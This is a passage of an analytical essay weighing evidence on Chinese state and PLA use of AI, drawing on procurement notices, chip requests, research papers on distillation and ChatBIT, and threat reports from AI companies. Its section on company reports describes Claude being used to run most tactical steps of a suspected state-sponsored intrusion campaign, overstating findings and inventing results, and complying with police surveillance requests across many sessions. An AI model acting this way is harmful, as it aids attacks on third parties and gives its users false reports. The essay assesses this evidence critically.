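The company's history shows how hard it is to classify a vendor as nontraditional. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a voice-recognition firm that helped build surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in 2021, but iFlytek executives were behind the new owners. Another nontraditional vendor, Sichuan Tengden, sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, the TB-001, which has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues call this one of the first known cases of a company that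 is not state-owned supplying the PLA with a complete military system. But Tengden's founder had been a deputy director at a state aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested in the company. The researchers relied on firms' own disclosures about their ownership, and they acknowledge that many of these vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

### How far military-civil fusion has gone

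*Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, a 2021 CNAS report by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, cautioned Americans against treating the policy as an accomplished fact. Yoram Evron, who studies Chinese military procurement, argued that year that China's purchasing reforms had had only limited success. State-owned groups had historically won the overwhelming majority of military contracts, and private firms faced barriers they often could not overcome.

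The award notices are good evidence that some of those barriers have since eased. Hundreds of companies outside the traditional defence industry now repeatedly win PLA contracts, as do civilian universities. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 AI-related contracts and Tsinghua University won seven. East China Normal University won five, although an Australian register of Chinese universities' defence links had rated it low risk.

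The change is slower when measured by contract value. State-owned enterprises received 63 per cent of the disclosed value in the table, and nontraditional vendors received 26 per cent. Their share of all military AI work is probably smaller than public notices suggest, because the PLA publishes requests partly to reach companies that have not worked with it before, while it has usually given major weapons contracts directly to state-owned groups.

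McFaul and colleagues present bidding success rates as another sign of competition. Nontraditional vendors won 61 per cent of the contracts they bid for, compared with 63 per cent for state-owned enterprises. They caution that the data are incomplete because each notice lists at most three bidders. If ten companies compete for a contract, seven of the losers are missing from the record, which makes success rates look higher than they were. The figures are too weak to show that state-owned enterprises have lost their advantages.

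The data also don't show that the fusion policy caused the change. China's commercial technology sector grew enormously in the same years, and companies with useful products might have sold to the PLA without the policy. Winning a public tender can also lead to subsidies and to more profitable contracts that the PLA offers by invitation only. Thousands of bidders competing for small contracts look more like a market than a system in which the Party orders companies to help. The Party may still have the power to give such orders, but in these records the PLA mostly pays companies for their help.

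### DeepSeek in the tenders

In the six months before October 2025, Cheung and Lau found dozens of PLA procurement documents that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the resulting contracts. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a private firm that builds computing equipment mainly around Huawei processors. Its defence contracts, worth tens of millions of yuan, were all for AI hardware. A contract that calls for DeepSeek may therefore be mostly an order for Chinese-made servers with a free model installed.

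Cheung and Lau acknowledge that the dozens of notices mentioning DeepSeek are a tiny number on a site that carries 25,000 notices a day. But most military purchasing has nothing to do with language models, so this comparison makes the evidence look weaker than it is. The share of notices for language models that mention DeepSeek would be more useful, but they do not give that figure.

Cheung and Lau also report that experts at a PLA artillery academy considered DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small drones. The experts thought V3 more suitable, but warned that it sometimes gave unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Cheung and Lau conclude that the PLA's adoption of DeepSeek "remains nascent".

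For the police, the researchers relied mainly on articles in Chinese policing journals rather than tenders. The articles describe DeepSeek analysing faces, vehicles and crowds on live video, but most of these uses were still pilots. Officers mostly used the model to draft documents and do other basic tasks.

### One notice from Anhui

In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui Province, in eastern China, advertised for a cyber range, or practice network, called a "Cybersecurity Professional Capability Generation Support System". The unit wanted it to "achieve intelligent integration with DeepSeek and other large models", with functions including "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In April 2026, shortly before a House committee considered new limits on chip exports, McFaul and Bresnick described the notice in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced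 U.S. Compute*.

| Question | What the notice establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the system? | A military unit in Anhui | Whether senior commanders had made it a priority |
| What did the unit want? | A cyber range connected to DeepSeek and other models | Which version of DeepSeek, and how much of the work it would do |
| What was it for? | Practice that included attack and penetration | Whether the AI would play the enemy, assist trainee hackers or help prepare a real operation |
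| Did the unit get it? | It invited suppliers to offer one | Whether anyone won the contract, at what price, and whether they delivered |
| Did DeepSeek take part? | The unit wanted to use its model | Whether the company knew |
| Did it work? | Nothing | Whether trainees or attacks became any better |

The purpose is the most important open question. "Capability generation" suggests training, which could be defensive, since defenders need a convincing attacker to practise against. Other armed forces, including America's, also train on cyber ranges. But people who learn to break into a practice network can use the same skills on a real one, so a training purpose offers little reassurance to a likely target.

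A provincial unit named DeepSeek in a specification within about two months of R1's release, which is good evidence of eagerness and of a purchasing system that can react quickly. The later notice from July 2026, cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, also includes the phrase "intelligent attack". Demand may have spread, or officers may have been copying a standard specification.

McFaul and Bresnick write that the Anhui notice shows the PLA "is exploring" the use of such models in cyber operations, and the evidence supports that. They also write in the article that their findings show the PLA "is deploying" commercial models for military purposes, but the examples they give are requests. In August 2025, a unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another buyer wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of uncrewed vehicles. To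 show deployment, they would need to match such requests with awards and signs of use.

### Requests for Nvidia chips

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips and did not need them to build its forces. The purchasing records contradict part of this. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests from 2023 to 2026 for advanced American-designed AI hardware. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which American export rules bar from sale to China. It wanted to use them with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba to study electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, work that could help to recognise or hide aircraft and ships. In July 2024 another unit tried to rent computing time and required the supplier to offer Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips.

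Other researchers have found the same pattern. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) covered an analysis by WireScreen, a software platform, of six years of purchasing records. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, returned to the subject in November in its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, the commission cited records from 2019 to 2025 in which bodies linked to the PLA sought A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development. The three findings are not independent, since the researchers may have read some of the same notices, but together they make it unlikely that CSET misread a few odd documents.

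AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) quotes the commission's conclusion that "China is seeking to evade US export controls". The records support this for chips that the rules covered at the time. But the main controls date from 2022, so a unit that asked for an A100 in 2021 was not evading them.

A purchase request also doesn't show that the buyer got the chip. McFaul and Bresnick list their examples under a heading that says the PLA "is acquiring" advanced American chips, but acknowledge that they cannot assess how much it uses them. A buyer who openly names a restricted chip presumably expects that somebody can supply it, which is a hint that some chips get past the controls. Newtalk does report one purchase, saying that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is under American sanctions, recently bought H200 chips and rented computing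 power. The university's record of military contracts makes a defence use plausible, but the purchase alone does not show what the chips were for.

Sixteen H100s would fill two ordinary AI servers, while DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3. An order of sixteen suits a laboratory that wants to run or adapt an existing model, but it would not be enough to train a leading one. AsiaOne also mentions a Reuters review that found more than $3 billion in Chinese computing projects using restricted Nvidia chips, but that figure covers Chinese projects in general, not just the PLA's.

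Huang's claim that China could build its military without Nvidia is better supported. Many of the notices CSET collected require domestic technology, and Shanxi 100 Trust's sales show that the PLA is buying it. The commission replies that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips still trail Nvidia's, which would explain why units keep asking for American ones. Both can be right, since a unit may prefer an H100 but manage with a Huawei chip. The notices don't show how much worse its system would then be.

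### What outsiders can't check

None of these studies cover classified purchases. McFaul and colleagues say their data almost certainly understate how much AI the Chinese defence sector buys, and that they cannot claim the sample is representative. The lack of major weapons in the requests is therefore not evidence that the PLA keeps AI out of them.

There is also no good total to compare the numbers with. If the PLA's website carried 25,000 notices a day throughout 2023 and 2024, CSET's 9,000 requests were about one notice in 2,000. That ratio is a poor measure of their importance, because one notice may be for vegetables and another for a satellite-tracking system. The CSET studies don't provide the share of the budget that goes to AI or a count of American notices made with the same keywords, and both would be needed to call China's purchasing aggressive.

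Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests does not give the share of requests that led to contracts. Neither study traces individual requests to awards, one purchase can generate more than one request, and some of the awards must have followed requests from before 2023.

Probasco and colleagues quote from the requests without citing them, which is the hardest problem for other researchers. They explain that the documents are sensitive and no longer online, and they invite readers with questions to contact them. But they could have published archived copies, or at least titles and dates. Without those, a reader cannot check whether a phrase such as "target detection" refers to detecting warships or parking spaces. The awards study is easier to check because it gives the Chinese titles of many contracts and names the winners. Cheung and Lau's search of the PLA's website confirms that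 notices of this kind exist.

The PLA might plant a few false purchase requests to mislead foreigners, but posting thousands would waste the time of the suppliers it is trying to attract. A more realistic concern is that it will hide sensitive purchases, now that foreign researchers have shown how much they can learn from these notices. If the number of public AI requests falls in the next few years, the PLA may be buying less AI or hiding more of what it buys.

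## Research papers and patents

While purchase notices show what PLA units want from suppliers, research papers and patents show what the PLA's own scientists, and the universities that work with them, are trying to build. Many are online, often with an English abstract, and they include technical details that officials leave out of speeches. But it is easy to read too much into them, because many published experiments never become equipment.

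### How investigators link a paper to the military

A paper's link to the military is usually its authors' employer. NUDT belongs to the PLA, but its staff also publish ordinary computer science, and papers by mixed teams are even harder to classify. In 2024, Li Ronghan and four colleagues published a method for teaching small language models to reason step by step. Four of the five worked at Xidian University, and the other worked at a counter-terrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary internal security force. The abstract covers commonsense and mathematical reasoning and doesn't mention a military use. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung 2026) nonetheless gives the laboratory as an example of a military institution copying American models.

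The employer can also be unclear. PLA units publish under five-digit cover numbers, and one paper discussed below came from Unit 96941 in Beijing. Cheung thinks the unit may belong to the Rocket Force, which has the numbers beginning with 96. Reuters called it an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit. Both descriptions could be right, but readers would draw different conclusions from them.

A funding note is often better evidence, because the funder presumably expected to benefit from the research. In 2024, Cui Xiaolong and colleagues described a military language model for "intelligent command" and credited a People's Armed Police innovation project. The funder and the model's purpose both relate to security, so there is little doubt that this was security research. But armed forces also pay for basic science, and one grant may support many unrelated papers.

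Investigators also rely on the purpose authors state for their research. Authors have reason to exaggerate it, since mentioning battlefield use may please a defence funder even if the experiment only involved sorting photographs.

Patents require more caution than papers. An applicant has to describe an invention but does not have to build it, and the examiner does not check whether anyone has bought it. Chinese universities have long rewarded staff for patents, and local governments have subsidised them, so some are filed mainly to raise patent counts. China also has a system of secret defence patents, which outsiders cannot search.

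### Banned chips and a very fast planner

Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and purchasing records for the October 2025 story that made the P60 vehicle well known. According to the version in The Jerusalem Post, researchers at NUDT and the Seven Sons filed 35 patent applications over two years that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip, and 15 AI-related applications that cited Huawei's Ascend chips. In June 2025 the Rocket Force's engineering university applied for a patent on a system that finds targets in satellite and aerial images, and said it had used A100s to train the system.

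This is fairly good evidence that military researchers still depended on American chips, since Beijing was pressing them to use Chinese ones and they gained nothing by naming Nvidia. It is weaker evidence of smuggling, because Reuters could not tell whether these chips had left the United States before the 2022 controls. The number of patents also doesn't show how many chips were used, because one server can support many projects. Nvidia's spokesman said that small quantities of old, second-hand products enabled nothing new. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but a university can train an image-recognition system on a handful of chips.

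The performance claims are much less reliable. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Reuters could not verify this, and the figures are suspicious. The human team would have to assess a scenario every 17 seconds for two days without a break, so the researchers probably did not time a real team. Their system would have to assess about 208 scenarios a second, but a language model normally needs seconds to write even a short assessment, so ordinary simulation software probably produced most of the assessments. The claim also leaves out whether any of them were right.

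Beihang University, known for military aviation research, filed a patent for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to attack small drones and light aircraft. Reuters counted two dozen tenders and patents for drones that would recognise targets or fly in formation with little human help, but could not confirm that all the drones had been built.

### Generative AI for intelligence officers

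In *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) examined how the PLA uses generative AI in intelligence work. She used PLA newspaper articles, academic papers, patents, purchasing records and company publicity, mostly from 2023 onwards. She did not test the technical claims, and warned that the developers and sellers of such tools have reason to exaggerate how well they work.

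The most ambitious document was a patent, granted in May 2025, from a research academy owned by Norinco. The inventors proposed adapting ChatGLM, an open-weight model from Zhipu and Tsinghua University, with material from spies, intercepted signals, satellite images and public sources. They claimed it could help at every stage of intelligence work, from planning what to collect to evaluating the results. But researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science had complained in 2023 that they lacked suitable training data and that secret material was difficult to use for training. Norinco's inventors would have to solve that problem for their system to work as described.

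Haver judged that the PLA and the defence industry had "very likely" used foreign models, including OpenAI's and Meta's, to build intelligence tools. Some of her evidence is specific. A patent application from the Academy's War Research Institute, for instance, described using the interface to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to adapt a model that turns news into data on political and economic events. Other evidence is weaker. NUDT put OpenAI's logo in its diagrams for a satellite-image system, but Haver could not tell whether it had used any OpenAI product. Another institute's application named a long list of models, including Google DeepMind's Gopher and Sparrow. DeepMind never released either to the public, so at least part of that list must be background reading.

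The purchasing records were far more modest than the patents. Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI, but only three likely cases of military or defence-industry buyers acquiring or seeking it for intelligence. Another 15 cases were plausible but unconfirmed. One of the three likely cases, the only one for which she reported bidding results, was a system to spot outbreaks of infectious disease from online data.

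The 2024 annual report of TRS, a Chinese data firm, came closer to showing a fielded system. It listed NUDT and the PLA's National Defense University among the customers for the firm's intelligence model. Inventing customers in an annual report is a legal risk, so TRS probably did supply them. But both institutions teach and do research, and the report does not show whether working analysts rely on the model. Haver concluded that it was unclear how far the PLA would adopt generative AI for intelligence, or how well it would work.

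### ChatBIT

One paper became an international story on 1 November 2024, when Reuters published an exclusive headlined "Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama". *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) had described the model, ChatBIT, a few months earlier. Three of the paper's six authors worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one at another civilian university and two at the Academy of Military Science. The grant they acknowledged came from Beijing's civilian science foundation, so a search of funding notes alone would have missed the military connection.

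The team collected about 100,000 military dialogues from the internet and used them to further train LLaMA-13B, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2023. They compared the resulting model, ChatBIT, with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot also built from Llama. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. These tests measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, so a system trained on military dialogues should do well on them simply because it has learned the vocabulary. An answer that gave the wrong range for a missile could share almost every word with the correct one, so the scores do not support the team's conclusion that ChatBIT was more accurate and reliable.

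The headline was defensible, since its developers intended ChatBIT for military use. But ChatBIT was a small research model that had outperformed one weak model, and the abstract does not indicate that any unit had used it. The paper also states that existing language models produced too much false information to be used directly for military intelligence.

Meta told Reuters that its terms banned any use by the PLA, and that one outdated model hardly mattered when China was investing so heavily in its own AI. Three days after the story, Meta made an exception to its ban on military use for American national security agencies and their contractors. Chinese researchers could still use the model, which they already had on their own machines. Their experiment had nonetheless become part of the public argument for giving the American military better access to newer models.

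### Distillation

ChatBIT's makers started from a model they could download. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models on their own servers, but a researcher who can send questions to those models can still learn from the answers. Toner (2026) defined distillation for the US Senate as prompting one model for outputs and using them to train another.

*Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization* (Su and McMillan, 2023), a paper from the University of Notre Dame in Indiana, gives a simple example. The researchers wanted a small model that could explain computer code in one sentence. They sent GPT-3.5 about 2.15 million pieces of open-source code and asked for a one-sentence description of each. They then trained a much smaller model on the pairs of code and description. Training took ten and a half hours, and the resulting model could run on a single graphics card. In a blind comparison,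 programmers preferred GPT-3.5's description 52 per cent of the time and the small model's 46 per cent. However, the small model had learned only this task and could not do most of the other things GPT-3.5 could.

The technique is common and often legitimate, but American security agencies warned in September 2026 about Chinese firms' large-scale use of it (Kelley 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). In July, Reuters had reported, based on more than 80 papers and patents, that Chinese military researchers were using the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models to train their own. Cheung had analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters checked the literature and added about two dozen cases.

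Not all of the 80 papers fit that description. "Distillation" also covers shrinking one's own model to run on weaker hardware, and some of the examples in the version on MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, seem to be of this kind. NUDT researchers shrank an image-processing model so that drones could analyse video when cut off from their operators. A team at the Academy of Military Science ran a shrunken target-recognition model in a simulated naval operation. Reuters named no American model in either case. Another team, at the PLA's Army Engineering University, was working on defences against distillation. Cheung also wrote that most of the public-security research involved distilling Chinese models. Neither he nor Reuters said how many of the papers used outputs from American models.

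The lead example was the paper from Unit 96941, *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Reuters reported that the unit's researchers had used GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military source code, and had then trained a model to run inside military networks. But the paper's abstract does not mention military code. It follows the Notre Dame abstract almost sentence by sentence, including the concern about sending code to an "untrusted third party" and the small model's 350 million parameters. The main result, as Cheung quotes it, is also the same, with no significant difference from GPT-3.5 in accuracy, completeness or concision.

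Reuters may have found the military code in the body of the paper. But if the unit had sent secret code to GPT-3.5, it would have given that code to an American company, which the paper said organisations wanted to avoid. The researchers more likely repeated a published American experiment, perhaps with public code, to see whether the method would suit them. That would still show that a PLA unit wanted the technique.

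At least three notes in Cheung's article also seem to point to the wrong papers. For example, his source for a social media monitoring tool is a study of attacks on military command systems. He cites a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as a case of researchers trying to hide a model's origins, but its title and his own note indicate that they were hiding signs of tampering in a model that several parties train together.

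A stronger case comes from the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry. Researchers there used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for software that monitors social media. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. This is good evidence that researchers in China found an American model useful and had some way of reaching it, though the work was for censorship rather than war.

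Cheung argues that the papers understate what China can do, because journals take one or two years to publish and researchers have reason to conceal their best work. The delay does mean that most of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. But later work could also have failed, or switched to Chinese models, which are now much better. The papers are most reliable on what the researchers tried and which tools they used, because researchers would gain no credit by inventing a dependence on a foreign rival. Claims about how well the result worked are the least reliable, and the papers almost never report whether a unit went on to use the system.

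### The same method applied to American papers

The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, funded Su and McMillan, so an investigator would classify their work as civilian research. The same experiment at Unit 96941 counts as military. That difference is evidence of who is interested in the research, but it doesn't change what the software can do.

A Chinese analyst who applied the usual rules to the United States would find a great deal of apparently military AI research. The Pentagon's research agencies fund AI work at many American universities. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs Lincoln Laboratory for the Pentagon, so a rule that treats every paper from a defence-linked university as military would include its work on medicine and climate. *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025), published in a US Army War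 College journal, proposed "AI-driven distillation" to help commanders. The term there means condensing information into short guidance, but a keyword search would group the paper with those by the researchers copying GPT-3.5. PLA scholars already study American sources in this way. In May 2024 one described a Pentagon programme to use generative AI on public intelligence, according to Haver.

The American papers would probably show less dependence on foreign chips. Some would name Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen, which American researchers also download. The search would also be a poor guide to what American forces have in service. Outsiders learned from press reports that the United States had used AI against Iran, and China has no press free to report on the PLA's use of AI in the same way.

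## What AI companies see on their own systems

American AI companies can watch people using their models, and they publish reports on some of the users they ban. These reports are the most direct public evidence of suspected Chinese state operators using AI in their work. But outsiders can check very little of their content, and the companies have a commercial interest in how Washington sees China.

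### From an account to a government

A provider can see an account's email address, payment details and network address, the times of its requests, and everything the user types or uploads. OpenAI and Anthropic bar users in China, so users there typically connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be somewhere else. Investigators therefore rely heavily on what users write.

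OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) explains who the company thought was behind two groups of accounts. Users in one group wrote in simplified Chinese and had ChatGPT polish reports on their own work. OpenAI concluded that they were probably staff at a private technology company that had provincial governments as clients. Users in the other group asked for risk assessments of protests and petitioners, as Chinese police might, and one called the social media accounts they ran a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters. OpenAI thought this group was probably serving the Party's interests, but could not establish which institution it belonged to.

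Some clues about who is using a model are much stronger than others. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a user who told the company's model, Claude, that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. Two other cases shared an exit point on a commercial VPN, which is weak evidence on its own because many unrelated customers can use the same one.

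Investigators also compare users with groups they already know. OpenAI could not determine where some fake job applicants were, but its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked them to North Korea because their behavior resembled schemes that others had publicly attributed to that country. Such comparisons are reliable only if the earlier attribution was right and nobody else has copied the group's methods.

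When a user in China works on the state's priorities, the hardest thing to establish is whether the state ordered the work. Chinese agencies hire contractors, but a contractor may also be looking for new clients. Anthropic sometimes rates its confidence in its judgements as low, medium or high, though it does not always explain the rating.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful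 intrusions.

People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take. Claude mapped the networks, looked for weaknesses, tested passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

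The percentage depends on what one counts, and Anthropic did not publish its calculation. A conventional scanning program also sends thousands of probes without human input, so it would account for most of the work if one counted actions. The attackers mainly used existing open-source tools, but it was new for a model to choose the next tool and interpret the results. The time a person spent is better evidence of that change than the number of requests.

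Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and "critical discoveries" that were already public. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic gave no error rate, so readers can't tell how much of the model's work was useful.

The report names no victims and contains no indicators of compromise, the network addresses, domain names and file signatures that defenders use to search their own systems for the same intruder. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the lack of indicators, though he thought existing defences would probably catch the open-source tools anyway. Anthropic also did not explain why it had named China, which makes the attribution hard to check. It may have withheld details to protect victims or an investigation.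 China's foreign ministry said the company was making accusations without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

Later descriptions are more cautious. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues hacking campaigns, lists the group as having a "likely China nexus". Its summary closely follows Anthropic's account, so it is not independent confirmation. By September 2026 Anthropic was referring to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign".

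In that later report Anthropic also wrote that sophistication had "stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". For example, a group in Changsha, in southern China, targeted about fifty organisations and found more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in network equipment in a single month. At least two of its members were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group ran thirteen AI agents that collected public material on subjects including the US military, which is consistent with having a state customer. But all of its hands-on break-ins were against victims inside China, which would be unusual for a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic called the work espionage but did not say that the state had ordered it.

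The students' case weakens Anthropic's 2025 attribution of GTG-1002 if the company relied on how "well-resourced" and "professionally coordinated" the group seemed. The attribution could still be sound if Anthropic traced the group's servers or recognised its targets.

### Police, spies and weapons engineers

Most of the Chinese state work in the September 2026 report is closer to office work than to hacking. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that people linked to the governments of China, Mali and Iran used Claude for surveillance. Anthropic described seven Chinese cases of surveillance or military work.

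| What the users did with Claude | Who Anthropic thinks they were | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to recruit informants with access to Uyghur army units in Syria | A contractor for state security, rather than its own officers (low confidence) | Outreach and offers of payment; no recruit reported |
| Compiled files on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | An intelligence operation aligned with the government | One office doing the work of many teams |
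| Monitored petitioners and dissidents at home and abroad | A city's cyber police, a police academy student and a local state security bureau | Daily reports, and a list of ten citizens to "control" |
| Wrote briefings on critics and foreign news coverage | A contractor with government clients (medium confidence) | 15 to 30 or more articles processed a day |
| Drafted a proposal for an anti-torpedo system | Someone associated with a defence manufacturer | More than 200 pages; no contract reported |
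| Built software for jamming radars and suppressing air defences | A researcher with links to the PLA Academy of Military Sciences | Twelve versions, tried in simulation |
| Studied foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers | A defence intelligence writer leading a team of three | Briefings for senior officials |

The state security bureau comes closest to having a system in service. Its staff used Claude to produce daily briefings on overseas dissidents, then wrote a manual for producing them. They also asked Claude for the meeting point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Purchase notices and papers had not shown this kind of routine use by a working office. Anthropic could not show what happened to the people in the briefings, or to the ten citizens on the police academy student's list.

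The radar-jamming software is more alarming, but it was at an earlier stage. Partway through the project, its developer changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, air bases and Patriot missile batteries. The change shows which war the developer had in mind, but not that any PLA unit has the software or that its calculations would be accurate for real radars.

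Anthropic also saw requests from people who thought they were using Chinese models. It says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and collected the answers for training. One Moonshot customer, probably affiliated with the PLA, loaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. Engineers using DeepSeek were building a case management system for a city's police, including a tool that compared people's movements with police records. These two cases are valuable because Chinese officials presumably do most of their AI work on Chinese models, whose makers have little reason to publish such reports.

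### Influence campaigns and their reach

OpenAI's disclosures are mostly about propaganda and monitoring. In February 2025 it described a China-linked tool that monitored social media in Western countries and sent reports to Chinese security services, according to the Washington Examiner. In June it said that four of the ten operations it had disrupted in three months probably came from China, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). By October it had found users linked to Chinese government bodies who wanted help monitoring social media on a large scale, IT Brew (2025) reported. Some asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for an "early warning" system that would track the travel of Uyghurs and others classed as high-risk.

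The most revealing case came in February 2026. A user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The user also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider effort against critics at home and abroad, which OpenAI called "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained". The tactics included running thousands of fake social media accounts, according to MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026). OpenAI learned most of this from the user's status reports rather than from anything ChatGPT had produced. They are good evidence that the operation exists, but officials writing for their superiors have reason to exaggerate its success.

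In June 2026, OpenAI measured the reach of two campaigns and found almost none. Accounts in the first complained that data centres were raising Americans' electricity bills, and OpenAI found no meaningful spread of their posts beyond the operation's own activity. Accounts in the second attacked American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI rated that campaign Category One, the lowest of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which means its content stayed in one community on one platform.

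Influence operations from other countries did better. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian operation that it rated Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). None of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report came from China. These cases don't support the idea that China leads in AI propaganda, though leaked files from Chinese contractors are better evidence about campaigns that don't use American models.

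### Google and Microsoft

Google can see more than the requests people send to its Gemini models, because it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for victims. In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a suspected China-linked actor had used Gemini at several stages of an intrusion campaign, including scouting targets and researching phishing. The campaign resembles Anthropic's case from the same month but doesn't confirm it. In February 2026 Google said that hackers were becoming more productive at reconnaissance, deception and writing malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* named one Chinese group involved, TEMP.Hex, also known as Mustang Panda.

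By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described an "industrial-scale application" of AI by attackers, with groups linked to China and North Korea using it to look for software flaws. Attackers may be working faster and using AI more widely as a result, but neither change would show how many more victims there were.

Microsoft identified more than 200 instances of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content in July 2025, according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian. This is the company's best-known figure, but it is even harder to apply to China because it covers several countries. It also doesn't show how many people believed the content. The Republic's *Microsoft* reported that China denies such charges and says the United States is trying to "smear" it while carrying out cyberattacks of its own.

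### How far to trust the companies

The reports leave out any use of models that people run on their own machines. OpenAI noted that the Chinese strategy it uncovered in February emphasised locally run Chinese open-weight models, and the developer of the radar-jamming software ran one alongside Claude. Chinese state use is therefore almost certainly greater than the companies can see. The users they catch may also be unusual, perhaps because they are careless or need something Chinese models do badly.

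The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable, not typical misuse. It gave a rare broader view in its work on biological risks, where it searched 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions", not all of them necessarily Chinese. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Without similar figures for police or military users, nobody can say whether seven cases are a large or tiny share of Chinese state activity on Claude.

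The companies also have a self-interest in what they publish. OpenAI used its October 2025 report to point to its policy submission to the White House, according to IT Brew. A company that needs data centres also benefits if the public associates opposition to them with Beijing, although OpenAI acknowledged that the debate was legitimate and found that the campaign had barely any audience. Anthropic accused seven Chinese competitors of copying its models in its September report, published while the company was planning to sell shares to the public, as WDBO reported.

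Anthropic's choice of culprits is better evidence of good faith than its embarrassing disclosures. It has also blamed officials of the United Arab Emirates, a French advertising agency and a surveillance company believed to be Israeli-Singaporean, and none of these accusations helps an argument about China. The companies' defenders can also point to the embarrassment. Anthropic admitted that in one of the police and state security cases Claude had complied across many sessions without anything stopping it, which could worry future shareholders. But the reports also serve as advertising, and Anthropic ended its 2025 espionage report by arguing that the abilities the attackers had exploited made Claude crucial for defence.

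Agreement between companies is also evidence, but it is weaker than the number of reports suggests because the companies share information. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* credits an Anthropic disclosure with letting OpenAI link two influence operations to one actor. The companies' separate findings about Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li, are more persuasive. OpenAI found users trying to harass him, and Anthropic found police-linked users monitoring his account. This overlap makes it unlikely that either company invented the pattern, but it doesn't prove that the same people were involved, because Li is an obvious target for Chinese security services.

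## Domestic security and influence work: leaked files, examined software and statistical studies

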